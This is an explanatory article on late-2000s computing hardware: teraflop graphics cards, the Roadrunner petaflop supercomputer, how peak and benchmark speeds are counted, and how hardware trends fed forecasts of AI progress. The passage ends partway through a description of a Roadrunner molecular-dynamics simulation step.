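# Teraflop graphics cards, petaflop supercomputers and exaflop projections: hardware growth in the late 2000s and forecasts of AI

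## What do teraflop, petaflop and exaflop measure?

TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. Its *June 2008* (2008) list, published on 18 June, put Roadrunner first. IBM built Roadrunner for Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it was the first computer to sustain a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. A week after the list came out, the chipmaker AMD (2008) launched the Radeon HD 4850, a graphics card for gamers that the company said was the first to reach a trillion operations per second.

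A thousand of the cards could not have done Roadrunner's work, even though their teraflops add up to a petaflop. The card's trillion operations per second is a maximum calculated from its specifications for 32-bit numbers, while Roadrunner's quadrillion was measured on a running program that used 64-bit numbers. Comparing their costs per flop is therefore misleading. A thousand cards would cost about $200,000 at AMD's suggested retail price of $199, and the whole Roadrunner project cost about $120 million, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*.

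These speeds had risen fairly steadily for decades, and people based forecasts on the trend. Engineers projected another thousandfold gain by 2015 to 2020. Some futurists used the same trend to predict when brain-equivalent computers, human-level AI and a singularity would arrive. The singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for unaided humans to follow.

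### Counting operations

Computers store numbers with a fractional part in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation in which some bits hold the significant digits and others hold an exponent that sets the position of the point. A floating-point operation, or flop, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. A machine's speed is the number of flop it completes per second, written flop/s. In common usage, a megaflop is a speed of 10^6 flop/s, although the word sounds like an amount of work. Each later prefix is a thousand times larger, so a gigaflop is 10^9 flop/s, a teraflop 10^12, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18.

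The total number of operations, counted in flop, relates to flop/s as kilometres do to kilometres per hour. In June 1997 ASCI Red, an Intel supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, solved a system of 235,000 equations in 235,000 unknowns. Henry, Fay and colleagues (1998), in *The Performance of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, put the work at roughly 2N^3/3 operations for N equations, which here comes to 8.7 × 10^15 flop. At the measured speed of 1.338 teraflops, the run must have lasted about an hour and 48 minutes. A machine that sustained a petaflop would complete the same operations in under nine seconds. Researchers state the size of an AI training run as a total number of operations.

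### Peak and sustained speed

The peak speed of a chip is the product of three numbers:

peak flop/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

Suppose a chip has 100 arithmetic units that can each do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and its clock ticks a billion times a second (1 gigahertz). Its peak is 100 × 2 × 10^9 flop/s, or 200 gigaflops. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this peak as a "paper computation" and a sort of speed of light for the machine, since the manufacturer in effect guarantees that no program will run faster.

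The formula holds only if every unit always has its next two numbers ready. Often they are still in memory, which is slow. Henry and colleagues at Intel measured the resulting slowdown on ASCI Red, where each processor could finish one operation per cycle at 200 megahertz, for a peak of 200 megaflops. In one simple test, a processor multiplied two lists of a million numbers, pair by pair. Each multiplication required four transfers to or from main memory at three cycles apiece, so the processor could do at best one operation every twelve cycles, or about 16 megaflops. The measured speed was 4 or 5 megaflops. On CTH, a shock-physics program that Sandia ran for days at a time, it was about 17 megaflops, even though 97 per cent of the data came from caches, the small fast memories packaged with the processor.

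That is under a tenth of ASCI Red's peak, and such a low share was not unusual. Kogge (2011), an engineer who had led a US defence study of future supercomputers, reported in *The Tops in Flops* that realistic applications typically used 5 to 10 per cent of a machine's peak.

Sustained speed therefore depends on the program, so a ranking needs the same program for every machine. The TOP500 uses Linpack, which times a machine as it solves a dense system of linear equations, meaning one in which hardly any of the coefficients are zero. The first version had 100 equations and a later one had 1,000. According to Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, computers then became so fast that even 1,000 equations took negligible time, after which owners could choose the number of equations.

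TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* sets out the remaining rules. The machine must use LU factorisation, a systematic form of the method taught in school: subtract multiples of one equation from the others to eliminate an unknown, repeat until one unknown is left, then work backwards to find the rest. The score is the operation count, 2n^3/3 plus a much smaller remainder, divided by the time. Owners may tune the software, but they must use at least 64-bit precision. They may not use shortcuts such as Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations, because the score would then count operations the machine never performed.

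Linpack scores are close to peak because the processor can do so much arithmetic on each number it fetches. For n equations, the number of operations grows as n^3 and the number of coefficients only as n^2. ASCI Red's run had 55 billion coefficients, and each took part in about 157,000 operations on average. A programmer can split the table of coefficients into blocks that fit in the cache and do many operations on each block before fetching the next. Henry and colleagues found that on very large problems at least 93 per cent of the run time went on multiplying matrices in this way, and that a pair of processors ran at 345 megaflops out of a possible 400 while doing so. The whole machine reached 73 per cent of its peak. Eleven years later, Roadrunner reached 74.5 per cent, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

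Few scientific programs do as many operations on each number as Linpack does, so the TOP500 also publishes results for a second benchmark, called HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient). Most of the coefficients in HPCG are zero, and the machine passes through its data repeatedly, doing only a few operations on each number before it needs the next. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the head of the November 2026 list, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It sustains 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, or 80 per cent of that peak. On HPCG it reaches 22 petaflops (0.022 exaflops), which is less than one per cent of its peak, though it is still the fastest machine in the world on that benchmark (TOP500, 2026).

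The choice of benchmark also changes how machines compare. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), the American El Capitan beats Japan's Fugaku by only 9 per cent, though it is four times as fast on Linpack. Which benchmark is more useful depends on the workload. HPCG is probably more relevant to simulating airflow. Neural networks are closer to Linpack in that they spend most of their arithmetic on large matrix multiplications.

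### Precision

A computer's speed depends as much on the number of bits in each number as on the program. A 64-bit number (FP64) holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number (FP32) about seven and a 16-bit number (FP16) about three. AI chips also use FP8 and FP4, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so more arithmetic units fit on a chip, and each transfer from memory brings more numbers. Berkeley Lab noted in an account of one such chip that most scientific applications still need 64 bits, because rounding errors build up over a long calculation.

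Graphics cards of the late 2000s were much slower in FP64 than in FP32. In June 2008, AMD announced a card for scientific computing, and Guru3D's *AMD FireStream 9250 breaks one teraflop barrier* gave its speed as one teraflop in FP32 and a little over 200 gigaflops in FP64. Linderman (2010) calculated three peak speeds for a rival Nvidia processor, the Tesla C1060, all of them correct, with the highest twelve times the lowest. The processor had 240 cores running at 1.44 gigahertz. At three FP32 operations per core per cycle, its peak was 1.04 teraflops. The third operation was a multiplication, which helped only programs that had an extra one to do, and without it the peak fell to 693 gigaflops. In FP64, the peak was 86 gigaflops.

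Supercomputer ratings also depend on precision. A third benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do most of the work in low precision and then refine the answer to full accuracy, which Linpack forbids. LineShine scores 7.92 exaflops on it, 3.6 times its Linpack result. TOP500 reported 16.7 exaflops for El Capitan, whose accelerators are much faster at low precision. So in late 2026 the world's fastest computer was China's LineShine by Linpack but the American El Capitan by HPL-MxP.

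### A games console and a supercomputer at 1.8 teraflops

Kogge illustrated the progress in hardware with a small table comparing ASCI Red, from 1997, with Sony's PlayStation 3, from 2006. ASCI Red had a peak of 1.8 teraflops, occupied 150 square metres and drew 800,000 watts. The PlayStation 3's graphics chip alone had the same peak, and the whole console occupied 0.08 square metres and drew under 200 watts.

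TOP500's *ASCI Red* lists the supercomputer with 9,152 processors and a theoretical peak of 1,830.4 gigaflops, which is exactly one operation per cycle from each processor at 200 megahertz. These operations are 64-bit additions and multiplications, and programmers could use any of them. The machine reached 1,338 gigaflops on the Linpack benchmark.

The console's figure comes from a press release that Sony Computer Entertainment (2005) issued the year before the launch. It lists 1.8 teraflops for a graphics chip running at 550 megahertz, with no breakdown. That works out to almost 3,300 operations per cycle, far more than outside counts of the chip's programmable units. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists 24 pixel pipelines doing 16 operations per cycle each, or 211 gigaflops, plus 40 gigaflops for the units that handle the corners of shapes. Microsoft, which made a competing console,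 arrived at 229 gigaflops in Xbox Wire's *Xbox 360 vs. PS3 (Part 3 of 4)*. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA GeForce 7800 GTX GPU Review* (2005) gives a higher count of 648 operations per cycle for a closely related PC chip. At the console's clock speed, that would make 356 gigaflops, still only a fifth of 1.8 teraflops.

Sony did not explain the rest, which most likely came from fixed-function circuitry. The chip designer Arm explains in *Flipping the FLOPS* that graphics chips do some of their floating-point arithmetic in programmable units and some in circuits with a single built-in job. One such job is working out where a piece of surface texture is stored in memory. This arithmetic is real and can be counted, but the circuits that do it can't be reprogrammed to solve equations or to simulate a nuclear weapon, the task ASCI Red was built for.

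The match is worse at 64-bit precision. Graphics chips of that generation worked with 32 bits at most, so a PlayStation owner would have had to use the main processor, the Cell, for 64-bit arithmetic. Berkeley Lab put the FP64 peak of the Cell's eight vector cores at 14.6 gigaflops, and Sony enabled only seven of them. ASCI Red's peak was about 125 times higher. Kogge was right that supercomputer speeds eventually reach the living room, but ASCI Red's speed had not yet done so. In his table, the console does the same work on a four-thousandth of the electricity. On the FP64 figures, it does about 30 times as much arithmetic per watt, which is still a large gain for nine years.

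### Moore's law and the power wall

Much of that progress came from smaller transistors. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law doesn't cover speed, but for decades chips also got faster, because smaller transistors switch faster and run at lower voltage, so designers could raise the clock speed with each generation without overheating the chip.

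This stopped around 2005, when clocks had reached about 3 gigahertz. Individual transistors could go faster, Kogge explained, but many millions of them doing so at once would give off more heat than a chip could practically shed, a limit engineers call the power wall. A chip's power consumption rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. Once the voltage had stuck at around 1 volt, engineers could no longer lower it to offset the extra power a faster clock would use.

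Transistor counts still kept rising, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to perform more operations at once. In *Limitations of the PlayStation 3 for High Performance Cluster Computing*, Buttari, Dongarra and Kurzak (2007) named power consumption and heat among the limits pushing the industry towards multicore designs, which put several processors on one chip. Graphics chips took the same approach much further, with hundreds of simple arithmetic units.

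The clock speed of the record machines rose sixteenfold between 1997, when ASCI Red ran at 200 megahertz, and 2008, when Roadrunner's main processors ran at 3.2 gigahertz. LineShine, in 2026, runs at 1.55 gigahertz, less than half Roadrunner's rate, but its peak is about 1.5 million times that of ASCI Red. In the peak formula, the clock contributes less than a factor of eight to that increase. The rest comes from more cores and more operations per cycle. LineShine has some 1,500 times as many cores, and its published peak implies 128 operations per core per cycle, against one for ASCI Red. Unlike a faster clock, which speeds up any program, 13.8 million cores help only a program whose work divides into millions of pieces that can run side by side.

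### From two speeds to a doubling time

Forecasters usually express growth of this kind as a doubling time, and two dated speeds are enough to work one out:

doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log2(later speed ÷ earlier speed)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two speeds is the number of doublings between them. ASCI Red entered the June 1997 list, still incomplete, with a Linpack score of 1,068 gigaflops, according to TOP500. Roadrunner topped the June 2008 list with 1,026 teraflops. The ratio is 961, or 9.9 doublings in 132 months, which gives a doubling time of about 13 months. The scores are comparable because both are for Linpack in 64-bit arithmetic. Starting from the completed ASCI Red of November 1997, at 1,338 gigaflops, gives almost the same doubling time.

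Small differences in doubling time make a large difference to a long forecast. Over twenty years, a 13.3-month doubling multiplies speed by about 270,000, and an 18-month doubling by about 10,000. Growth in the TOP500 record also partly reflects machine size, because the record passes to a different machine every few years and the newer one is usually bigger. Roadrunner had 17 times as many cores as the ASCI Red of June 1997. The record grew by a factor of 961 between those two machines, while transistor counts that doubled every two years would have grown by a factor of 45.

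## How did graphics cards reach a teraflop in 2008?

The Radeon HD 4850 reached a teraflop with a slow clock and a great many arithmetic units. AMD gave it 800 units running at 625 megahertz, about a fifth of the clock speed of Roadrunner's main processors. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak in FP32 is

800 × 2 × 625,000,000 = 1,000,000,000,000 flop/s

The card drew at most 110 watts. AMD designed it for games, which is why it had hundreds of arithmetic units when a good desktop processor had four cores.

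### Why pictures suit parallel hardware

A game represents its world as a mesh of triangles. For each frame, the graphics card works out where the corners of every triangle fall on the screen, finds the pixels inside the triangle, and computes a colour for each pixel from the surface's texture and the light falling on it. Where surfaces overlap, it keeps the colour of the nearest one. The card runs the same short program for every pixel of a surface, with different numbers. No pixel's result depends on its neighbour's, so a chip can work on thousands at once and in any order.

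Jen-Hsun Huang (2009), who ran AMD's main graphics rival, Nvidia, estimated the computation this work required in *The GPU Computing Tipping Point*. A large screen had 2.3 million pixels, and the card coloured each of them about three times per frame because objects overlap. Huang assumed four colour components per pixel and 100 instructions per component, at 1.5 flop per instruction. At 60 frames per second, with a separate view for each eye, that comes to about 500 gigaflops. He gave a figure of 96 gigaflops for a four-core Intel processor.

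A graphics chip also doesn't have to finish any single pixel quickly. At 60 frames per second, a chip running at 625 megahertz has about ten million clock cycles per frame, and the player can't tell whether a pixel was ready early or late in that interval. An ordinary processor, or CPU, usually has to finish one task as soon as possible, and each step may depend on the one before. Its designers therefore fill much of the chip with circuits that predict the next instruction, reorder instructions to avoid waiting, and keep recent data in large caches. The arithmetic units are a small part of the whole, and in two processor designs that Nvidia's Stephen Keckler (2011) presented at a conference, they used only 4 and 6 per cent of the power.

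In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), the Intel engineers Lee, Kim and colleagues described how a graphics processing unit (GPU) does without most of this machinery. Their example was Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, which has 240 arithmetic units in 30 clusters of eight. Each cluster has a single circuit that fetches an instruction, which the eight units then carry out on 32 data items over four cycles. A CPU core needs its own fetching and scheduling circuits to process far fewer items with each instruction.

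The GPU also has little cache. Each cluster has 16 kilobytes of shared memory, while Intel's Core i7-960 has 8 megabytes of shared cache. A cluster runs copies of the program, called threads, in groups of 32. When one group has to wait for data from slow memory, the cluster switches to another. Each cluster can hold up to 32 groups, so the chip's 30 clusters can have 30 × 32 × 32, or 30,720, threads in progress at once.

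This design delivers far more arithmetic per transistor. The HD 4850's chip has 956 million transistors and the Core i7-960 has about 700 million, but the Intel chip's FP32 peak is only 102 gigaflops, so AMD's chip has about seven times the peak per transistor. It is also less flexible. If half the threads in a group follow one branch of a program and half follow another, the hardware runs the branches one after the other, and half the units do no useful work during each branch.

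### From fixed circuits to CUDA

Early 3D graphics chips followed a sequence of steps built into their circuits, and game developers could do little more than change the settings. In the early 2000s chipmakers began to let developers supply their own short programs, called shaders, to process pixels and the corners of triangles. A developer wrote a shader as if for a single pixel. The hardware automatically started a copy for every pixel, and the copies did not communicate while they ran, as the 2005 conference talk *Multiple Cores, Multiple Pipes, Multiple Threads* explained.

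The first programmable graphics chips had separate units for corners and for pixels, as the PlayStation 3's did, so one kind could sit idle while the other was overloaded. In 2006 Nvidia replaced them with a single pool of identical units that could do either job. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, treat this design as the start of Nvidia's line of data-centre chips.

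Some scientists were already using graphics cards for calculation, but they had to express their problems as image rendering. They stored the data as textures, wrote the calculation as a shader, and read the answer from the colours of the finished image. Nvidia's CUDA software, released in 2007, made this unnecessary. To add two lists of a million numbers in CUDA, a programmer writes a function in a version of C that adds one pair, then launches a million threads. Each thread receives a number that identifies its pair. Threads can also be grouped into blocks that share a small, fast memory, and threads in a block can wait for one another, so CUDA can handle many calculations that don't split into fully independent pieces.

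CUDA's early audience was small. In 2008 programmers downloaded it 150,000 times, and there were 27 applications for it, according to HPCwire's *GTC15 Keynote Highlights 10x GPU Computing Growth* (2015). In a second talk, Keckler (2011) counted more than 100,000 active developers and 350 universities teaching CUDA.

AMD had the faster chip in 2008 but put less effort into software for general computing. In *RV770*, a review of the HD 4800 series, Smalley (2008) wrote that AMD seemed to treat general computing as secondary to graphics. More than two months after the launch, Smalley had heard of consumer programs in development but had not seen one running.

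### The HD 4850 and its rivals

AMD had claimed a teraflop days before the HD 4850 went on sale, when it presented the FireStream 9250, a card for scientific computing, at a supercomputing conference in Germany. Engadget's *AMD's FireStream 9250* reported that it was the first processor to pass a teraflop, cost $999 and drew 150 watts. It used the same chip as the $199 HD 4850 but was not due on sale until the third quarter.

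Smalley explained that the chip is only a fifth as fast in FP64 because its 800 units sit in sets of five, and all five have to combine for one 64-bit operation. With 160 sets, the peak formula gives 160 × 2 × 625 megahertz, or 200 gigaflops.

The table applies the formula to the leading cards of 2006 to 2010. Nvidia's advertised figures for its first two cards in the table, shown in brackets, include the extra multiplication that few programs could use. The last column gives average speed in games relative to the ATI Radeon HD 4850, which is set to 100, from TechPowerUp's page *ATI Radeon HD 4850*.

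| Card | Launch | Units × clock (MHz) | FP32 peak (gigaflops) | FP64 peak (gigaflops) | Speed in games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 128 × 1,350 | 346 (518) | none | not listed |
| GeForce GTX 280 | 2008 | 240 × 1,296 | 622 (933) | 78 | 160 |
| Radeon HD 4870 | 2008 | 800 × 750 | 1,200 | 240 | 129 |
| Radeon HD 5870 | 2009 | 1,600 × 850 | 2,720 | 544 | 220 |
| GeForce GTX 480 | 2010 | 480 × 1,401 | 1,345 | 168 | 250 |

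Nvidia's GTX 280, released about a week before the HD 4850, therefore fell 7 per cent short of a teraflop. Linderman's calculation of 1.04 teraflops for the Tesla C1060, a scientific card with the same chip, is also slightly too high. Nvidia's slides, *Tesla* (2009), list 933 gigaflops for that card. The higher figure fits each of the four processors in the S1070, which run at a faster clock speed.

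Peak speed didn't reliably predict performance, even in games. The GTX 280 was 60 per cent faster than the HD 4850 although its advertised peak was lower, and the GTX 480 beat the HD 5870 with half the peak. One likely reason is that AMD grouped its units in sets of five. To keep all five busy, the software had to find five independent operations in the same thread, and often it couldn't. Nvidia's units each worked on a different thread, so they didn't have this problem. Differences in memory probably contributed too.

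### How memory limits a teraflop

The HD 4850 can move 63.55 gigabytes per second between its chip and its memory, according to TechPowerUp. That is about 16 billion FP32 numbers per second, at four bytes each. To keep all its units in use at a trillion operations per second, the chip has to perform about 63 operations on every number it moves.

Many calculations do much less. Suppose a program multiplies each number in a long list by a constant and adds the result to the matching number in a second list. For each pair, it reads two numbers and writes one, 12 bytes in all, and does two operations. The memory can move 63.55 billion bytes per second, enough for 5.3 billion pairs, so the best possible speed is 10.6 gigaflops. That is about one per cent of the card's peak, and adding more arithmetic units wouldn't raise it.

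Lee and colleagues measured this operation on the GTX 280 and got 88.8 gigabytes per second, out of a theoretical 141. That works out to about 15 gigaflops, or 1.6 per cent of the card's advertised peak. Faster memory also helped in games. AMD's HD 4870 has the same 800 units as the HD 4850 and a clock only 20 per cent faster, but its newer type of memory has nearly twice the bandwidth, and it ran games 29 per cent faster.

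Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave energy figures for chips in *The Future of GPU Computing* (2009). One 64-bit operation took about 50 picojoules, while moving a 64-bit number to or from the chip took 1,000, or 20 times as much. A chip 20 millimetres on a side had room for 4,000 arithmetic units, which at 1.5 gigahertz would use 300 watts for arithmetic alone. Chipmakers could therefore fit more arithmetic units on a chip than they could power, let alone supply with data.

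### Were GPUs a hundred times faster than CPUs?

Nvidia advertised very large gains for scientific programs. Huang's slides from 2009 list speed-ups of 137-fold in molecular dynamics, 130-fold in quantum chemistry and 123-fold in the lattice Boltzmann method, which simulates fluid flow. The table of peaks makes these hard to believe, because the GTX 280's advertised peak was only nine times that of a four-core Intel processor, and its memory bandwidth was less than five times as high.

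Lee and colleagues tested such claims on 14 small programs that perform the core calculations of larger ones, such as matrix multiplication, sorting, image filtering and option pricing. They ran each program on the GTX 280 and the Core i7-960, and either tuned the code for each chip or used the best existing version. They did not count the time taken to copy data to the graphics card, and this omission favours the GPU.

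The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. The lattice Boltzmann program ran five times as fast, close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. The largest gain was 14.9-fold, in a program that detects collisions between objects and could use the card's special circuits for looking up textures. The CPU was faster on two programs. One was sorting, where the GPU needed twice as many passes through the data because its local memory was small. The other simulated colliding bodies in batches, and the GPU had to return control to the CPU between batches.

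The advertised peaks overstated the GPU's advantage over the CPU in matrix multiplication. The CPU reached 94 gigaflops, or 92 per cent of its peak. The GPU reached 364 gigaflops, which is 39 per cent of the advertised 933, or 59 per cent of the peak without the extra multiplication. The GPU was less than four times as fast as the CPU, although its advertised peak was nine times as high and matrix multiplication suits GPUs well.

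The Intel team found that many of the earlier studies claiming hundredfold speedups had compared carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code, and that some had used a laptop processor as the CPU. A programmer who moved an old program to a GPU and saw it run 100 times faster had achieved a real gain. But much of that gain came from rewriting the program, and rewriting it for the CPU would also have made it considerably faster.

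Intel had an interest in the result. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, objected that the company had compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent CPU while its own graphics chip, Larrabee, was repeatedly delayed. The objection is fair, but a newer card would not have borne out the claims. The HD 5870 has 2.9 times the GTX 280's advertised peak. Even if every program had sped up by that factor, which is a generous assumption, the average would have risen only from 2.5 to about 7. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, also pointed to a paper by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who likewise found that GPUs had a modest advantage once programmers had tuned both the GPU and CPU versions.

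Peak performance rose tenfold from a desktop processor in 2007 to a graphics card in 2008, but most of that gain came from changing to a different kind of chip. The switch from CPUs to GPUs could happen only once, so later growth had to come from better GPUs.

### Growth in speed per dollar

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, made the most recent estimate. It divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year after inflation, or a doubling every 1.7 years. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long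 does not count as an improvement.

Estimates of how fast the price of a teraflop falls depend heavily on the numerical precision used. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of AI-generated content, fitted trends to Epoch's data on data-centre GPUs. At a fixed precision of FP16, the price fell by 30 per cent a year, halving about every two years. It fell by 41 per cent a year when the study used the lowest precision each chip supports.

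Longer records of FP32 speed show slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years in a dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Del Sozzo and colleagues found almost the same rate, 31 per cent a year, for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Among those with few FP64 units, FP64 speed per dollar grew by only 5 per cent a year.

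The measured growth in speed per dollar also depends on the starting card. Steven Ponce charted Epoch's data and found that the best available speed per dollar rose about a hundredfold between the GTX 280 in 2008 and a Radeon card of 2022. But the GTX 280 was expensive. The HD 4850 came out the same month at $199, or about $285 in 2024 dollars. That gives it about 3.5 billion flop/s per dollar, compared with roughly half a billion for the GTX 280 in the chart. Measured from the HD 4850, the rise is only about fifteenfold. These comparisons leave out electricity and cooling costs, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) notes.

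Over twenty years, a doubling every 2.5 years multiplies speed per dollar by 256, and a doubling every 1.7 years multiplies it by about 3,500. The supercomputer record rose far more, by a factor of 270,000, partly because the machines got bigger. The trend in speed per dollar is therefore the relevant one for predicting when a given amount of computing becomes affordable.

### Nvidia's forecasts for 2015

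In August 2009, bit-tech's *Nvidia predicts 570x GPU performance boost* reported that Huang had told a chip conference GPUs would become 570 times faster within six years, and CPUs only three times faster.

Huang's slide has something different. It gives the 570 as the gain for a CPU and GPU working together, and shows the sum: 50 × 1.5^6. Growth of 50 per cent a year for six years makes 11.4, and that is all the improvement in GPUs that he projected. The 50 was a gain he thought programs could already get by adding a GPU to a CPU. An earlier slide assumes that a GPU can take over 99 per cent of a program and run that part 100 times faster. The remaining 1 per cent still runs at the old speed, so the whole program speeds up by

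1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 100) ≈ 50

The hundredfold figure is the weak part of Huang's forecast. He got it by comparing 6.4 trillion GPU operations per second with half of a CPU's peak. No GPU in 2009 had a programmable peak near 6.4 trillion, so the count must include fixed graphics circuits, as Sony's 1.8 teraflops most likely did. If we replace 100 with the Intel team's average of 2.5, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2.5, and the forecast falls from 570 to 28.

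Dally made a prediction that is easier to check. VizWorld quoted him as expecting Nvidia GPUs with about 5,000 cores and 20 teraflops by 2015, on chips made with an 11-nanometre process. Nvidia's slides from July 2009 include a sketch with the same figures, plus a clock speed of about 3 gigahertz and memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. Nvidia noted that the sketch was not a product plan.

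Nvidia's flagship of 2015, the GeForce GTX Titan X, had 3,072 cores running at about 1 gigahertz, a peak speed of about 6.6 teraflops in FP32, and 336 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Its peak speed was a third of what Dally predicted, and its bandwidth was little more than a quarter of that in the sketch. The peak was seven times the 933 gigaflops of 2009, which is growth of 39 per cent a year, compared with Huang's 50 per cent. In games, the Titan X was less than five times as fast as the GTX 280, according to TechPowerUp's figures.

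Dally's forecast was more accurate about the number of cores than about their clock speed. Nvidia's Tesla K80, a scientific card from late 2014, had 4,992 cores, though they were spread over two chips. The clock speed was the forecast's largest error. Chipmaking had advanced more slowly than Dally expected, and Nvidia was still using a 28-nanometre process in 2015. Five thousand cores at 3 gigahertz would have produced far too much heat. Nvidia's graphics cards passed 20 teraflops in ordinary FP32 arithmetic in 2020, five years later than forecast.

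In November 2009 Dally also projected that a 300-watt GPU in 2017 would reach 40 teraflops in FP32 and 13 in FP64. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017 with the same power limit, reached only 15.7 and 7.8 in general arithmetic. But it also had tensor cores, a new kind of specialised circuit that the forecast did not include and that neural networks could use. Each tensor core multiplies two small FP16 matrices and adds a third in a single cycle, and together they could do 125 teraflops in FP16.

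Analysts still disagree about how to count tensor cores. In the Epoch analysis *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman puts growth in FP16 speed at 36 per cent a year and adds the gain from tensor cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues put tensor cores into the same series as earlier units and get 62 per cent a year, which is the better measure for someone who trains neural networks. Rahman's is better for programs that can't use tensor cores. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports a larger gain, a thousandfold in a decade, in the speed at which a single GPU runs trained AI models. Part of that gain comes from using fewer bits per number, a trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt can continue.

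The speeds of GPUs at different numerical precisions have diverged widely since 2008. The Nvidia B300, a data-centre GPU from 2025, has a peak of 14,000 teraflops in FP4, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, but roughly 75 in ordinary FP32 and about 1.25 in FP64. Its FP64 peak is only six times that of the HD 4850, AMD's $199 card from 2008, though it draws 1,100 watts, ten times as much. Its memory moves 8 terabytes per second, about 126 times as much as the HD 4850's. To reach its FP4 peak, the B300 has to do about 875 operations on every number it moves, compared with 63 for the HD 4850.

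## How were the first petaflop supercomputers built?

At 3:30 a.m. on 26 May 2008, Roadrunner ran Linpack at more than a petaflop in IBM's plant at Poughkeepsie, New York. Engineers had finished assembling it only three days earlier, according to Gray, in *The Roadrunner Supercomputer*. Like that summer's graphics cards, Roadrunner got its speed from chips with many simple arithmetic units, while ordinary processors ran the rest of the machine. Many people had doubted that such a hybrid could work on this scale, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *End of the road for Roadrunner* (2013).

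Los Alamos National Laboratory wanted Roadrunner mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The United States maintains its warheads without test explosions, so weapons scientists rely on computer models. One of Roadrunner's tasks was to help explain how energy flows inside a weapon and how this affects the yield. Before the classified work began, researchers used it for open science, including studies of nanowires, the evolution of HIV and a model of the universe with 70 billion particles. The project's $120 million covered three phases. The first was a conventional cluster, which Los Alamos was already using for weapons work while IBM developed the rest.

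### Inside Roadrunner

Roadrunner had 3,060 identical nodes. Each contained two dual-core Opterons, which are ordinary server processors from AMD, and four PowerXCell 8i chips from IBM, so every Opteron core had a PowerXCell of its own. The PowerXCell is a descendant of the Cell, the main processor of the PlayStation 3. It has eight vector cores, each of which can do four FP64 operations per cycle at 3.2 gigahertz, or 102.4 gigaflops for all eight. A ninth, general-purpose core adds 6.4 gigaflops. An Opteron core does two operations per cycle at 1.8 gigahertz, or 3.6 gigaflops. For the whole machine, that gives:

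PowerXCells: 12,240 × 108.8 gigaflops = 1,332 teraflops

Opteron cores: 12,240 × 3.6 gigaflops = 44 teraflops

The accelerators therefore supplied 97 per cent of the peak, the same share that HPCwire reported at the time.

The console's own chip would have been too slow at 64-bit arithmetic. Its vector cores stall for six cycles after each 64-bit instruction (Kerbyson, 2008, *Driving a Hybrid in the Fast-lane*), and 12,240 of these chips would have had a combined FP64 peak of less than 0.2 petaflops. IBM removed the stall in the new chip, which made it seven times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic, and raised its memory limit from 2 to 16 gigabytes.

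IBM needed the Opterons because the PowerXCell's ninth core, which runs the operating system, is typically five times slower than an Opteron. The Opterons handled files, the network and any program not adapted to the accelerators.

The machine filled 278 racks and weighed 250 tons, and 55 miles of cable connected its nodes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *First to Break the petaFLOPS Barrier*. It drew 2.345 megawatts while running Linpack and did 437 million operations per second for each watt. Connecting so many nodes reduced efficiency surprisingly little on this benchmark. *Programming the Linpack benchmark for Roadrunner* (2009) reports that a single node reached 77.8 per cent of its peak speed and the full system reached 74.6 per cent.

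### One step of a simulation

Few programs could use the accelerators so well. SPaSM, a Los Alamos program that simulates the motion of atoms, illustrates how work passed through a node. *369 Tflop/s Molecular Dynamics Simulations on the Roadrunner General-Purpose Heterogeneous Supercomputer* (Swaminarayan, Germann and colleagues, 2008) describes a test run with 49 billion atoms. The researchers divided the space into 12,240 blocks of four million atoms and gave each block to one Opteron core and its PowerXCell. The program then divided each block into small boxes, at least as wide as the maximum distance at which atoms in the model affect one another. The forces on an atom could therefore come only from atoms in its own box or an adjacent one.

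The simulation advanced in small steps of time. In each step:

1. The Opteron core sent the positions of its atoms to the PowerXCell's memory.
2. The vector cores calculated the forces between atoms in the same box. Meanwhile, the Opterons exchanged the positions of atoms near the edges of their blocks over the network.
3. The Opteron core passed on the edge atoms it had received, and the vector cores calculated the forces between atoms in adjacent boxes.
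4. The PowerXCell returned the forces. The Opteron core moved the atoms accordingly and handed over any that had left its block.

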